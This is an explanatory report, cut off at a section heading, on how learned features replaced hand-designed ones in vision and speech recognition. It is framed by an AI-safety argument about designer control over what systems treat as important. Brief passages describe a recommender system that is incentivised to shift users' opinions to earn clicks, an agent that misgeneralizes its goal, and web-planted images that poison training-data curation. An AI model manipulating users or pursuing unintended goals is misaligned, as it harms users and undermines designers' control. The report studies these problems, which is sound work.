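# Hand-designed and learned features in machine learning, and who decides what an AI system treats as important

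## What is a feature, and what does it mean for a system to treat one as important?

In machine learning, a feature is a measurable property of an input that a program can use to reach its answer. Examples include the direction of an edge in a photograph, the strength of a frequency band in a recording, and the pawn structure of a chess position. For decades, people chose these properties and wrote the code that computed them. Programs that form their own features from data have since overtaken that practice in image recognition, speech recognition and games. One argument in AI safety draws on this history to raise a worry about control. If nobody chooses an AI system's features, perhaps nobody chooses what it treats as important or what values it has. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on what "important" means.

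### A score from hand-picked features

Take a mail program that sorts incoming messages into spam and ordinary mail. Call a message x. A programmer decides that three properties are worth measuring and writes a function φ (the Greek letter phi) that turns any message into three numbers: how many links it contains, how many exclamation marks, and whether the sender is in the address book (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each of these is a hand-designed feature, meaning that a person wrote down how to compute it before any training began. The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

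score = w·φ(x) = w₁ × links + w₂ × exclamation marks + w₃ × known sender

A message that scores above 0.5 goes to the spam folder. This filter is a linear classifier on top of hand-engineered features, as many practical applications still were when LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed the field in *Nature*.

Training, not the programmer, sets the weights, using messages that people have labeled 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. Training needs an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower. Here it can be an error to lower, equal to half the squared difference between score and label. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

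Suppose all three weights start at 0, and the first message is spam with three links, two exclamation marks and an unknown sender. Its score is 0 and should be 1. The gradient for each weight under this objective is (score minus label) times the feature's value, which gives −3, −2 and 0. A step size of 0.05 changes the weights to 0.15, 0.10 and 0, which raises the message's score to 0.65. After many thousands of messages, the weights might settle near 0.3, 0.1 and −0.8.

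The program can learn only from the three numbers φ produces. It can never give weight to the hour a message arrived, because none of those numbers depends on it. It also adds 0.3 per link no matter who sent the message. If links are suspicious only when they come from strangers, the programmer has to notice this and write a fourth feature for the combination. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) called such feature engineering important but labor-intensive, a way of using human ingenuity to make up for what learning algorithms could not extract from data by themselves.

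Designing features is much harder for photographs. LeCun and colleagues use the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses can have very different pixels, while pictures of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can be nearly identical. A weighted sum of raw pixels cannot tell the two animals apart. A person or a learning algorithm has to supply features that vary with the kind of animal but not with its pose.

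### When training sets the features too

Now give φ adjustable numbers of its own. The message enters as a long list x recording which words and symbols it contains. A table of weights V, with one row per feature, combines the entries of that list, and a simple function replaces any negative result with 0:

φ(x) = max(0, Vx), and score = w·φ(x), as before

V starts as random numbers. Gradient descent adjusts V and w together, using the chain rule to compute the gradients for V. For the entry of V that connects input j to feature i, the gradient is (score − label) × wᵢ × xⱼ when feature i is above 0, and 0 otherwise. A row of V therefore changes only to the extent that the score depends on it. The set of features that the rows learn to compute during training is called a learned representation. Deep networks stack many such layers.

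The designer still chooses the number of rows in V, the function that cuts off negative values, the labeled messages, the objective and the step size, but no longer chooses what each row measures. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." One row might come to respond to the vocabulary of lottery scams, and another to a mix of invoice language and odd punctuation that no programmer would have thought to count.

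Finding out afterwards is also hard. Barez and colleagues define a network's concepts as reusable units of information that need not match anything people have a word for, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several that look unrelated. They use "feature" to mean a structure in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that predicts a concept and also changes the related behavior when someone manipulates it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, a property of the input, and confusing the two causes problems.

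### Representing, relying on and aiming at a feature

Representing a feature is different from relying on it, and both are different from aiming at it. Someone waiting at a bus stop sees that the approaching bus is green and that it is a number 12. They represent the color, and could report it an hour later, but they don't rely on it, because they would have boarded a blue bus just as readily. They do rely on the number, because they would not have boarded a 14, but they have no wish to change the number on any bus. They aim to be at work by nine, and would take something else if the company rerouted the 12.

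The standard way to test whether a neural network represents a feature is to freeze the network, record its activations, and train a second, simple classifier, usually called a probe or decoder, to read the feature from them. If the probe beats chance, the network represents the feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran this test on networks they had trained to classify synthetic images that varied in shape, texture and color by only one of those features. Probes could still read the other two features above chance, though less accurately than before training. A probe could even read color perfectly from one layer of an untrained network. Such a network has random weights, so it represents color without treating it as important in any useful sense.

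Showing that a system relies on a feature takes a different test, an intervention in which one changes the feature, holds the rest fixed, and measures how far the output moves. The size of that movement is the feature's salience. The hand-built spam filter, with its settled weights, gives a score of 1.1 to the same message with three links, two exclamation marks and an unknown sender. Adding the sender to the address book lowers the score to 0.3, which takes the message out of the spam folder. Deleting both exclamation marks lowers it only to 0.9, and the message remains in spam. Salience depends on the change made as well as the weights. Deleting all three links lowers the score by 0.9, more than adding the sender to the address book does, although the weight on each link is much smaller. A salience figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what change produced it.

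*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the idea formally. A policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, "responds to" a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision. The variable need not be among the inputs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so every optimal predictor responds to race without receiving it as an input. Gender is an input, but an optimal predictor need not respond to it because it carries no information about grades in this example.

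Experimenters can run the same kind of test on trained networks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) presented networks with 900 combinations of two features and recorded which feature the networks' decisions followed. This depended on both predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the right label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it).

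A network can represent a feature without relying on that representation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers i, j and k, computes the features φ(x) = (i+j, i+j+k, k), and combines them using the output weights w = (0, 1, 0). For the input 2, 3, 4, the features are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first feature finds i+j perfectly, but overwriting that 5 with a 50 leaves the output at 9 because the feature's weight is zero. Raising i in the input does raise the output, since the second feature contains the same sum. The network therefore relies on i+j as a property of its input, but not on the copy that the probe found.

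In a large network, nobody can tell which features matter by reading the weights. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, and measured how much worse its predictions became. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier intervention study had concluded that probes can find features a model uses, so it seems that they sometimes do.

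In a more recent experiment, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026, *Decodability is Not Causality*) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split its activations into 16,384 candidate features and ranked these twice, by how strongly a truth-detecting probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When they picked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, with features high on both lists flipping about 12 percent and probe-only features 8.5 percent. In this one model and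 task, the features the probe weighted heavily did affect the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

A system can aim at something when its outputs affect the situations it faces later. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Training adjusts the program's policy to increase total reward. Suppose the mail program now chooses which message to show at the top and gets a reward of 1 each time the user opens it. The program may rely on who the sender is, and training may also favor choices that change something about the user.

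Everitt and colleagues analyze a related case, a system that picks posts to maximize clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system can earn more reward by shifting those opinions. They call this an instrumental control incentive. It exists if, under every optimal policy, the choice of posts could still change expected clicks when it affected them only through the user's opinions. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the incentive to shift opinions while still favoring posts the user would like. The grade predictor relies on race but has no incentive to influence it, because its outputs cannot change an applicant's race.

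An incentive depends on an objective and the policies that do best on it, but a trained system may pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that could still get through game levels after conditions changed, but no longer pursued the goal of collecting coins.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a system as an agent if it would have come to behave differently had its actions affected the world differently. By this test, the bus passenger is an agent and a rock that happens to block a stream is not. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes a more skeptical view, arguing that one can describe any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, and that whether the goal is meaningful depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Claims about what a system aims at do seem to need more interpretation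 than claims about which features it relies on, which an experimenter can test by changing a feature and counting how many answers flip. In the rest of this report, "values" means what a system aims at, or gives priority to when considerations conflict, as distinct from what it can recognize.

### Direct and indirect control

A programmer has direct control when they set a feature or its weight by hand, for example by fixing the address-book weight at −0.8 or deleting the exclamation-mark feature. They have indirect control when they change the training data, the objective or the architecture (the network's layout) and leave the weights to learning. For example, they might add ten thousand spam messages from hijacked accounts of known senders and let training lower the address book's influence.

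Some measures fall in between. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university could stop its grade predictor from responding to race by withholding the high school from it. The designer removes this input by hand, but whether the salience of race drops to zero depends on whether another input correlates with race.

### The argument in premises

The argument from the history of features to a loss of control has five steps. It starts with a pattern that Sutton (2019), a reinforcement-learning researcher, turned into a general claim about AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

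1. In vision, speech and games, programs that learned their features overtook programs whose features people had designed.
2. The advantage is general, so advanced agents will learn their features too.
3. When a system learns its features, its designers do not directly set which ones it represents or how heavily it relies on each.
4. Designers will therefore not directly set what advanced agents treat as important.
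5. The same will hold for values: people will not be able to write them down by hand, agents will have to learn them, and designers will not directly set the result.

Step 3 is about what a system represents and relies on, while step 5 is about what it aims for. Step 4 could mean either, because "treat as important" can mean representing a feature, relying on it, or aiming for it. The word "directly" also limits the conclusion, since a designer who sets no feature by hand may still have a great deal of indirect control.

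## How did learned features replace hand-designed ones in computer vision?

In the decade before 2012, programs that recognized objects in photographs usually started from SIFT or HOG, two hand-designed ways of describing part of an image by the directions of its edges. Nearly every step in both methods relies on something true about how pictures work, which helps explain why so many researchers thought that people had to design vision systems.

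### What SIFT and HOG compute

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which Lowe designed to find the same physical spot in two pictures of an object, even if one picture is closer, tilted or darker. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next. A blob of a given size produces its strongest response at one level of blur, so the program keeps only points whose values are higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbors, 8 at the same level and 9 each at the levels above and below. With this step, Lowe built in the fact that an object looks bigger from nearby. The program then drops faint points, which noise would disturb, and points on an edge, whose position along the edge is uncertain. In Lowe's example image, 536 of 832 candidates remain.

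Around each surviving point, the program computes gradients, which give the direction in which brightness changes fastest and how steep the change is. It measures everything else relative to the most common direction, so tilting the camera changes little. It then divides a 16 by 16 grid of gradients into 4 by 4 squares and adds up the gradient strength in eight directions within each square. This gives a descriptor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. An edge can move a little within its square without changing these numbers much. Lowe took this tolerance from a model of cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at one orientation wherever it falls in a small area. In earlier simulations, allowing such shifts had raised recognition of objects rotated by 20 degrees from 35 to 94 percent.

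The last steps reduce the effect of lighting. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the differences between pixels. Doubling every pixel doubles all 128 numbers, and rescaling the list to length 1 cancels that. Uneven light on a solid object is harder to correct for, but it tends to change the strength of gradients more than their direction, so the program caps each number at 0.2 and rescales again. Lowe found 0.2 by experiment, using pictures of the same objects under different lighting. He chose the 4 by 4 layout and the eight directions by counting correct matches. Hand design therefore involved a good deal of fitting to data, done by a person.

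HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) applies similar measurements to a different job. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, wanted to detect people, and they described a whole window of 64 by 128 pixels instead of searching for distinctive points. The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 across and 16 down, and adds up the gradient strength in nine directions within each cell. It then groups the cells into square blocks of four and rescales the numbers in each block together, which evens out local contrast, such as a shadow across someone's legs. The blocks overlap, moving one cell at a time, so 7 fit across and 15 down:

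7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 directions = 3,780 numbers

The 128 cells on their own would give only 1,152 numbers, but most cells appear four times, each time rescaled with different neighbors. Dalal and Triggs found that these overlapping blocks were important for good results, as were fine bins for direction and fairly coarse ones for position. Coarse position bins suit people, whose limbs move around while their outline stays recognizable. HOG has no counterpart to SIFT's rotation step, presumably because pedestrians are usually upright. The compression also loses detail, so some patches of background end up with much the same numbers as a real object.

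### The pipeline of about 2010

A classifier needs a list of fixed length, but the number of SIFT points varies between images. A typical image of 500 by 500 pixels gives about 2,000. One solution was to sort descriptors from many training images into a few thousand clusters, known as visual words, and count how often each word occurred in a new image. Fisher vectors keep more detail. The program fits a mixture of bell curves to descriptors from many images, then records how the new image's descriptors differ from each curve in average position and spread. The University of Oxford's entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest used 1,024 curves and represented each image with about 135,000 numbers for each of two descriptor types (ImageNet, 2012). A linear classifier for each class then weighted those numbers, as the spam filter weights its three.

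Much of this pipeline was already learned from data. An algorithm found the clusters or curves without labels, and training on labeled images set the classifier's weights. People still designed the descriptors, and training could not change them.

Hand-designed features could improve further only if somebody thought of an improvement. For the contest's separate task of telling dog breeds apart, a team from the University of Jena reasoned that the head is the most reliable part of a dog because the body bends so much. They wrote a detector that looked for three circles in a triangle, representing the eyes and nose. By their own account, it failed on dark fur, in bad light, and whenever the head was out of the picture. They finished last of three teams.

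### ImageNet 2012

The main contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. A program could name five classes for each test image and made an error if none was correct. The three best teams using hand-designed features had error rates of 26.2, 27.0 and 27.1 percent. The University of Toronto's neural network, now usually called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3 percent.

That figure slightly overstates the network's advantage, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had extra training images. The team's entry that used only the supplied images had an error rate of 16.4 percent with five networks, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports 18.2 percent for a single network. The single network's error rate is still eight points lower than that of the best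 hand-designed system, while less than one point separated the top three hand-designed systems in the contest.

AlexNet takes in raw pixel values and has eight learned layers, the first five of which are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and uses the same weights at every position. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors, for a total of 34,848 weights. It would need about 44 billion if each of its 290,400 outputs had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 input numbers. The reduction depends on two assumptions that people built into the network: nearby pixels are related, and a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another. Such assumptions, built in before learning, are called priors and favor some solutions over others. Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that even ImageNet was too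 small to specify the task fully, so the model needed prior knowledge to make up for the missing data.

After training, the first layer's filters responded to edges at various orientations and to blobs of color. SIFT and HOG start from roughly the same measurements, so the network's advantage probably came mostly from the layers above, where training determined how to combine edges into larger patterns. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

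A hardware limit also shaped the features. The network did not fit in one graphics card's memory, so the team split it across two cards and connected the halves only at certain layers. In every run, the filters on one card became largely insensitive to color, while those on the other became largely specific to it. The team had not planned this specialization, but it resulted from how they chose to split the network.

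The team put some of the old knowledge about images into the training data. They trained the network on randomly shifted and mirrored crops of each picture and randomly changed the intensity and color of the light, because these changes don't affect what object the picture shows. Lowe had written the same fact about lighting into a formula, but the team left the network to learn features that tolerated the changes. The color changes alone lowered the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point.

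In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers had believed a system must be "carefully hand-designed using a detailed understanding of the nature of the task." A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from the contest's winners, and the contest alone doesn't support the general lesson they draw about learning and programming. AlexNet differed from its rivals in its features, classifier, 60 million adjustable numbers and week of training on graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the researchers who had spent years developing convolutional networks, and called the labeled dataset the essential missing ingredient.

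### Changing the features and keeping the task

Object detection, in which a program has to find every car or sheep in an image and draw a box around it, is a closer comparison. The standard test, PASCAL VOC, has 20 classes and is scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Progress on this test had slowed to small gains between 2010 and 2012.

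*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, a detector that kept much of the design of earlier ones. A hand-designed procedure proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, a network of AlexNet's design turns each region into 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier for each class scores them. On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 50.2, or 53.7 with a step that corrects the boxes. The leading type of HOG-based detector, the deformable part model, scored 33.4. An earlier system that used the same region proposals but described them with SIFT variants and visual words scored 35.1. That system used about 360,000 numbers per region and a more elaborate classifier, so neither the proposals nor the classifier can explain R-CNN's lead.

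Extra data can explain part of the improvement. The network was trained first on the 1.2 million ImageNet images and then on PASCAL's own. It scored up to 46.2 on the 2007 version of the test without the second round of training and 54.2 with it, against 33.7 for the HOG part model. One could call the ImageNet training an unfair advantage, but learned features are useful largely because they can improve with more labeled photographs, while HOG stays the same.

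Learning features did not guarantee a large gain, though. Two earlier groups had used learned features in part models, one with a vocabulary of small contour shapes and the other with a dictionary of 7-by-7-pixel patches. They improved on their own HOG baselines by 2.5 and 4 points. These features were shallow and learned from small patches. The large gain came only with a deep network and a large labeled dataset.

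The part model deserves a closer look because it seems so unlike a neural network. It describes a bicycle, say, with one coarse template for the whole object and several finer templates for parts such as wheels. Each part has an expected position and can move away from it at a cost. For an object at position s, the score is

score(s) = whole(s) + Σₚ max over q of [partₚ(q) − costₚ(s + vₚ − q)]

where whole(s) and partₚ(q) measure how well the templates match at those positions, and vₚ is the expected offset of part p. Suppose the wheel template matches with a strength of 3 in the expected place and 5 one cell to the left, and moving one cell costs 1. The model puts the wheel on the left and adds 4 to the score.

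Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) showed in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* that every step of a deformable part model's calculation is a network layer. Matching a template at all positions is a convolution. Finding the best position for a part is a general form of max pooling, a common operation that takes the largest value in a small window. In ordinary max pooling, moving the part carries no penalty inside the window and an infinite penalty outside it. Adding the parts' scores together at their offsets is another convolution, with a filter that people had filled in by hand with zeros and ones. Detectors usually have several versions of the model, such as one for side views and one for front views, and picking the highest-scoring version is also a known type of layer.

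The difference between the two traditions was therefore less about the kind of machine than about which of its numbers people fixed and which ones training set. It also became easy to take HOG out of a part model and put the fifth layer of an AlexNet-style network in its place. On the 2007 test, Girshick and colleagues measured these scores:

| Features under the part model | No parts | Eight parts |
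|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| Learned (fifth layer) | 43.3 | 44.4 |

The hand-designed system of parts added 8.5 points with HOG but only about 1 with learned features, probably because some of the fifth layer's features already responded to parts, such as a cat's head or a person's face. A variant that dropped explicit parts and just let these features shift slightly scored highest, at 45.2. The comparison with HOG isn't exact, because the team also changed how they chose negative examples. Under the usual practice, that variant scored 38.8, still well above HOG with all its parts.

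### Taking convolution out

Convolution remained the main built-in assumption. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested how much of it a network could do without. They adapted the transformer, a language-processing design that treats its input as a sequence of words, and changed it as little as possible. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. Each square becomes a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned table of weights converts into the network's internal format. From the first layer on, any square can influence any other, however far apart they are. Each square also receives a learned position label, but at the start of training these labels contain no information about which squares are neighbors.

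A Vision Transformer has to learn from examples what is built into a convolutional network, so it needs more data. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, Vision Transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. With 14 million images, they were competitive. With 303 million labeled images from a private Google collection, a Vision Transformer reached 87.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.5 percent for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection, and used about a fourteenth of the computing time. The best version reached 88.6 percent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias," where inductive bias is another term for a prior.

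The finding that training on more data can outweigh built-in assumptions applies here to the assumptions in convolutional networks, and to datasets much larger than ImageNet. When trained on ImageNet alone, convolutional networks did better than vision transformers, which fits the AlexNet team's view that built-in knowledge substitutes for missing data. Vision transformers also kept some hand-designed assumptions about images. People still cut the picture into squares, and when they moved a trained network to larger images, they stretched its grid of position labels by hand.

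### Learning without labels

All these networks learned from labeled images. Self-supervised models learn from the images alone. A prominent example, still widely used in 2026, is Meta's DINOv3, a Vision Transformer with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. The program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each image. The student receives one crop and is trained to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. It is also trained to reconstruct the teacher's features for individual patches. The student could satisfy the matching objective by giving the same output for every image, so the designers add a term that spreads the features of different images apart.

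DINOv3's features work for many tasks without further adjustment. Siméoni and colleagues froze the network, trained only the components on top, and beat specialized systems at detecting and outlining objects. *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses DINOv3 as a general-purpose baseline for ultrasound scans, although the model's main training set came from public Instagram posts. DINOv3 is the only learned component in *Back to the Feature* (2026), a system that estimates an object's position and orientation. This nearly reverses the arrangement of 2010, when systems applied learning on top of hand-designed features. A related family of recent models, including V-JEPA 2.1 and LeWorldModel (both cited in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, 2026), learns by predicting features of missing content.

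People still choose a great deal in such models, including what the network should ignore. If they train it to give the same output for two crops of an image, it learns to ignore framing, and if they also alter the crops' colors, it learns to ignore color. These choices may matter less as models grow. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that hand-crafted alterations can be removed with only a minor loss in performance, given enough data, computing power and model size, and that they help mainly by enlarging the dataset. Designers still use them, however. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tumor tissue, trains on color-altered crops, though in its final stage it compares them with the features of an unaltered view.

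The choice of data has a larger measured effect. Meta began with about 17 billion Instagram images. One procedure grouped them by visual similarity and sampled the groups evenly, which left 1.689 billion. Another retrieved images similar to those in datasets the team had chosen. The team also added ImageNet, which alone supplied a tenth of the training batches. In shorter test runs, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 percent for one trained on the raw images. The gap was wider for identifying plant and animal species, at 87.0 percent compared with 70.1 percent.

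Human choices also carry over from one model to the next. The grouping procedure measured similarity with DINOv2, the previous model, so DINOv2's features helped determine what counted as a balanced sample. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), DINOv2's training images came from a search for web pictures resembling a few million seed images, taken from collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks. Photographs that people once collected for labeling therefore still influence which images the newest models are trained on, even though the labels are no longer used. Anyone able to plant images on the web could also influence that selection, according to the same paper.

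Patches are a third choice, 16 pixels wide in DINOv3 and 14 in DINOv2. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) tested 14 current image encoders, trained to match pictures with text, on recognizing small details in high-resolution photographs. All of them scored within 10 points of chance. These networks evidently have not learned to pick up fine detail, though the test doesn't establish whether patches are the cause. They also have trouble with changes in viewpoint, the problem SIFT was designed to handle. *PoseBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which such models captured the surfaces of objects well but did not describe the same point consistently after a large change of view.

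Finally, designers step in when training produces features they don't want. As DINOv3 trained for longer, it kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at outlining objects. Patches that had nothing to do with each other were ending up with similar features. Siméoni and colleagues responded with a further objective, which they call Gram anchoring:

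L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S holds the student's features for one patch, scaled to length 1, so X_S X_Sᵀ is a table of the similarity between every pair of patches. X_G holds the features of an earlier copy of the network, from before the problem became serious. The objective penalizes differences between the student's table and the earlier copy's, but leaves the features free to change. Outlining improved markedly within 10,000 steps, even when the team added the objective after a million steps of ordinary training. The designers did not specify any features, but they measured a property of the features, decided it was wrong, and corrected it.

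## How far did learned features replace hand-designed ones in speech recognition?

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a contest between speech recognition systems. According to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, many entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems, but lost to newer statistical systems based on hidden Markov models, which did much more computation. The winning approach still started from a hand-designed description of sound, part of which remains in use in 2026.

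A hidden Markov model treats a spoken word as a chain of states, usually three for each speech sound, or phone. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each state tends to produce certain sounds. The states are called hidden because a recording contains only the sounds. To recognize speech, a program searches for the chain of states most likely to have produced the recording, taking into account which word sequences are common.

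Suppose a recording of "see" has three frames (short slices of sound), and the model has one state for each of the two phones. The *s* state fits the frames with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the *ee* state with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The model stays in a state with probability 0.6 and moves on with probability 0.4. The two ways of getting from *s* to *ee* then score as follows:

s, s, ee: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.086

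s, ee, ee: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.069

The program therefore puts the change of sound after the second frame. Because states can repeat, the same model works for slow and fast talkers. Until about 2010, the fit scores usually came from a separate Gaussian mixture for each state. These mixtures are sums of bell curves, which Fisher vectors also use.

### From a waveform to 39 numbers

The bell curves usually took mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, as input rather than the sound wave itself. Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012), in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, used fairly typical settings. The program takes a 25-millisecond window, which holds 400 numbers at 16,000 measurements a second, and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds. Each window is short enough that speech changes little within it. A Fourier transform then splits the window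 into frequencies. The program keeps the strength of each frequency and discards its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts.

Next, the program adds up neighboring frequencies using 40 overlapping filters. People can hear the difference between 200 and 300 hertz much more easily than between 5,000 and 5,100, so the filters are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Their spacing follows the mel scale, which tries to match the human perception of pitch. One common version is

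mel(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, the range up to 1,000 hertz covers 1,000 of the 2,840 mels below 8,000 hertz. It therefore gets about 14 of the 40 filters, although it is only an eighth of the frequency range.

The program then takes the logarithm of each filter's output, because people hear loudness roughly in ratios. Turning up the volume multiplies every output by the same factor, which only adds the same constant to each logarithm. The 40 results are called log-mel features.

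MFCCs need one more step, a cosine transform, which describes the 40 values as a sum of waves:

cₖ = Σₙ log(Eₙ) cos(πk(n − ½)/40)

Here Eₙ is the output of filter n. The first coefficient compares low frequencies with high ones, and later coefficients describe finer and finer ripples. The program keeps the first 12 and adds the overall energy. It also records how fast each of these 13 numbers is changing and how fast that rate is changing, for a total of 39 numbers.

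### A step that suited only one kind of model

The cosine transform is used more to suit Gaussian mixtures than to imitate hearing. Neighboring mel filters overlap, so their outputs tend to rise and fall together. A bell curve over 39 numbers requires 39 averages and 39 spreads if the numbers vary independently, but describing how each pair varies together requires another 741 values. The transform makes the numbers roughly independent, so the simpler curves fit well.

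Leaving out the pairwise values made the models much smaller. One system for transcribing telephone conversations, which used a similar set of 39 hand-designed features, had 9,304 states with 40 bell curves each, for a total of about 29 million adjustable numbers. Including the pairwise values would have raised the total to over 300 million.

A neural network has no such difficulty with inputs that vary together. Mohamed and colleagues trained networks to recognize phones in TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, and found that their best networks made 1.7 percentage points fewer errors with log-mel features than with MFCCs. To find out why, they ran a smaller comparison, which gave these phone error rates in percent:

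| Input | Numbers per window | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 123 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| All cosine coefficients | 123 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| MFCCs | 39 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| MFCCs plus random noise | 123 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

The full set of cosine coefficients contains the same information as the log-mel values, since the transform can be reversed, but it gave worse results. Mohamed and colleagues think the transform packs nearly everything useful into the first few coefficients and that networks have trouble ignoring the rest. The noise experiment supports this, because adding useless numbers to the MFCCs also raised the error rate. In the terms used earlier, the transform changed how available the information was to the network.

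### What the neural networks of 2012 replaced

The main announcement of the change was *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper from research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. It reported results on five large-vocabulary tasks. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

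| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls, test set 1 | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Switchboard telephone calls, test set 2 | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Bing voice search (percentage of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 (with much more data) | 12.3 |
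| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |

The networks replaced little besides the Gaussian mixtures. The hidden Markov model still handled timing, and a separate language model still estimated which words were likely to follow each other. The older systems also supplied the training labels by marking which state each moment of the recordings belonged to. The inputs were still hand-designed; Google's voice-input network, for example, received 11 consecutive frames of 40 log-mel values.

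Depth made the largest difference, as it had in vision. On the first Switchboard test set, a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4 percent, which was worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding five neighboring frames on each side to its input lowered the rate to 25.7 percent. A network with seven layers and about the same number of weights reached 19.6 percent, and better labels and some pruning of the weights accounted for the last point or so of the improvement. Researchers had tried networks with a single hidden layer about twenty years earlier, when they had neither the hardware nor the training methods for deeper ones.

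Hand-designed corrections for differences between speakers' voices could still narrow the gap in 2012. The Gaussian mixtures used them on broadcast news and YouTube, where the relative improvement was smallest (7 and 9 percent), although these tasks also differed from the others in other ways. On Switchboard, a Gaussian system with such corrections and 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.6 percent, almost the same as the network trained on 309 hours. According to Hinton and colleagues, later work suggested that such corrections helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learn something similar.

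### Learning the filters as well

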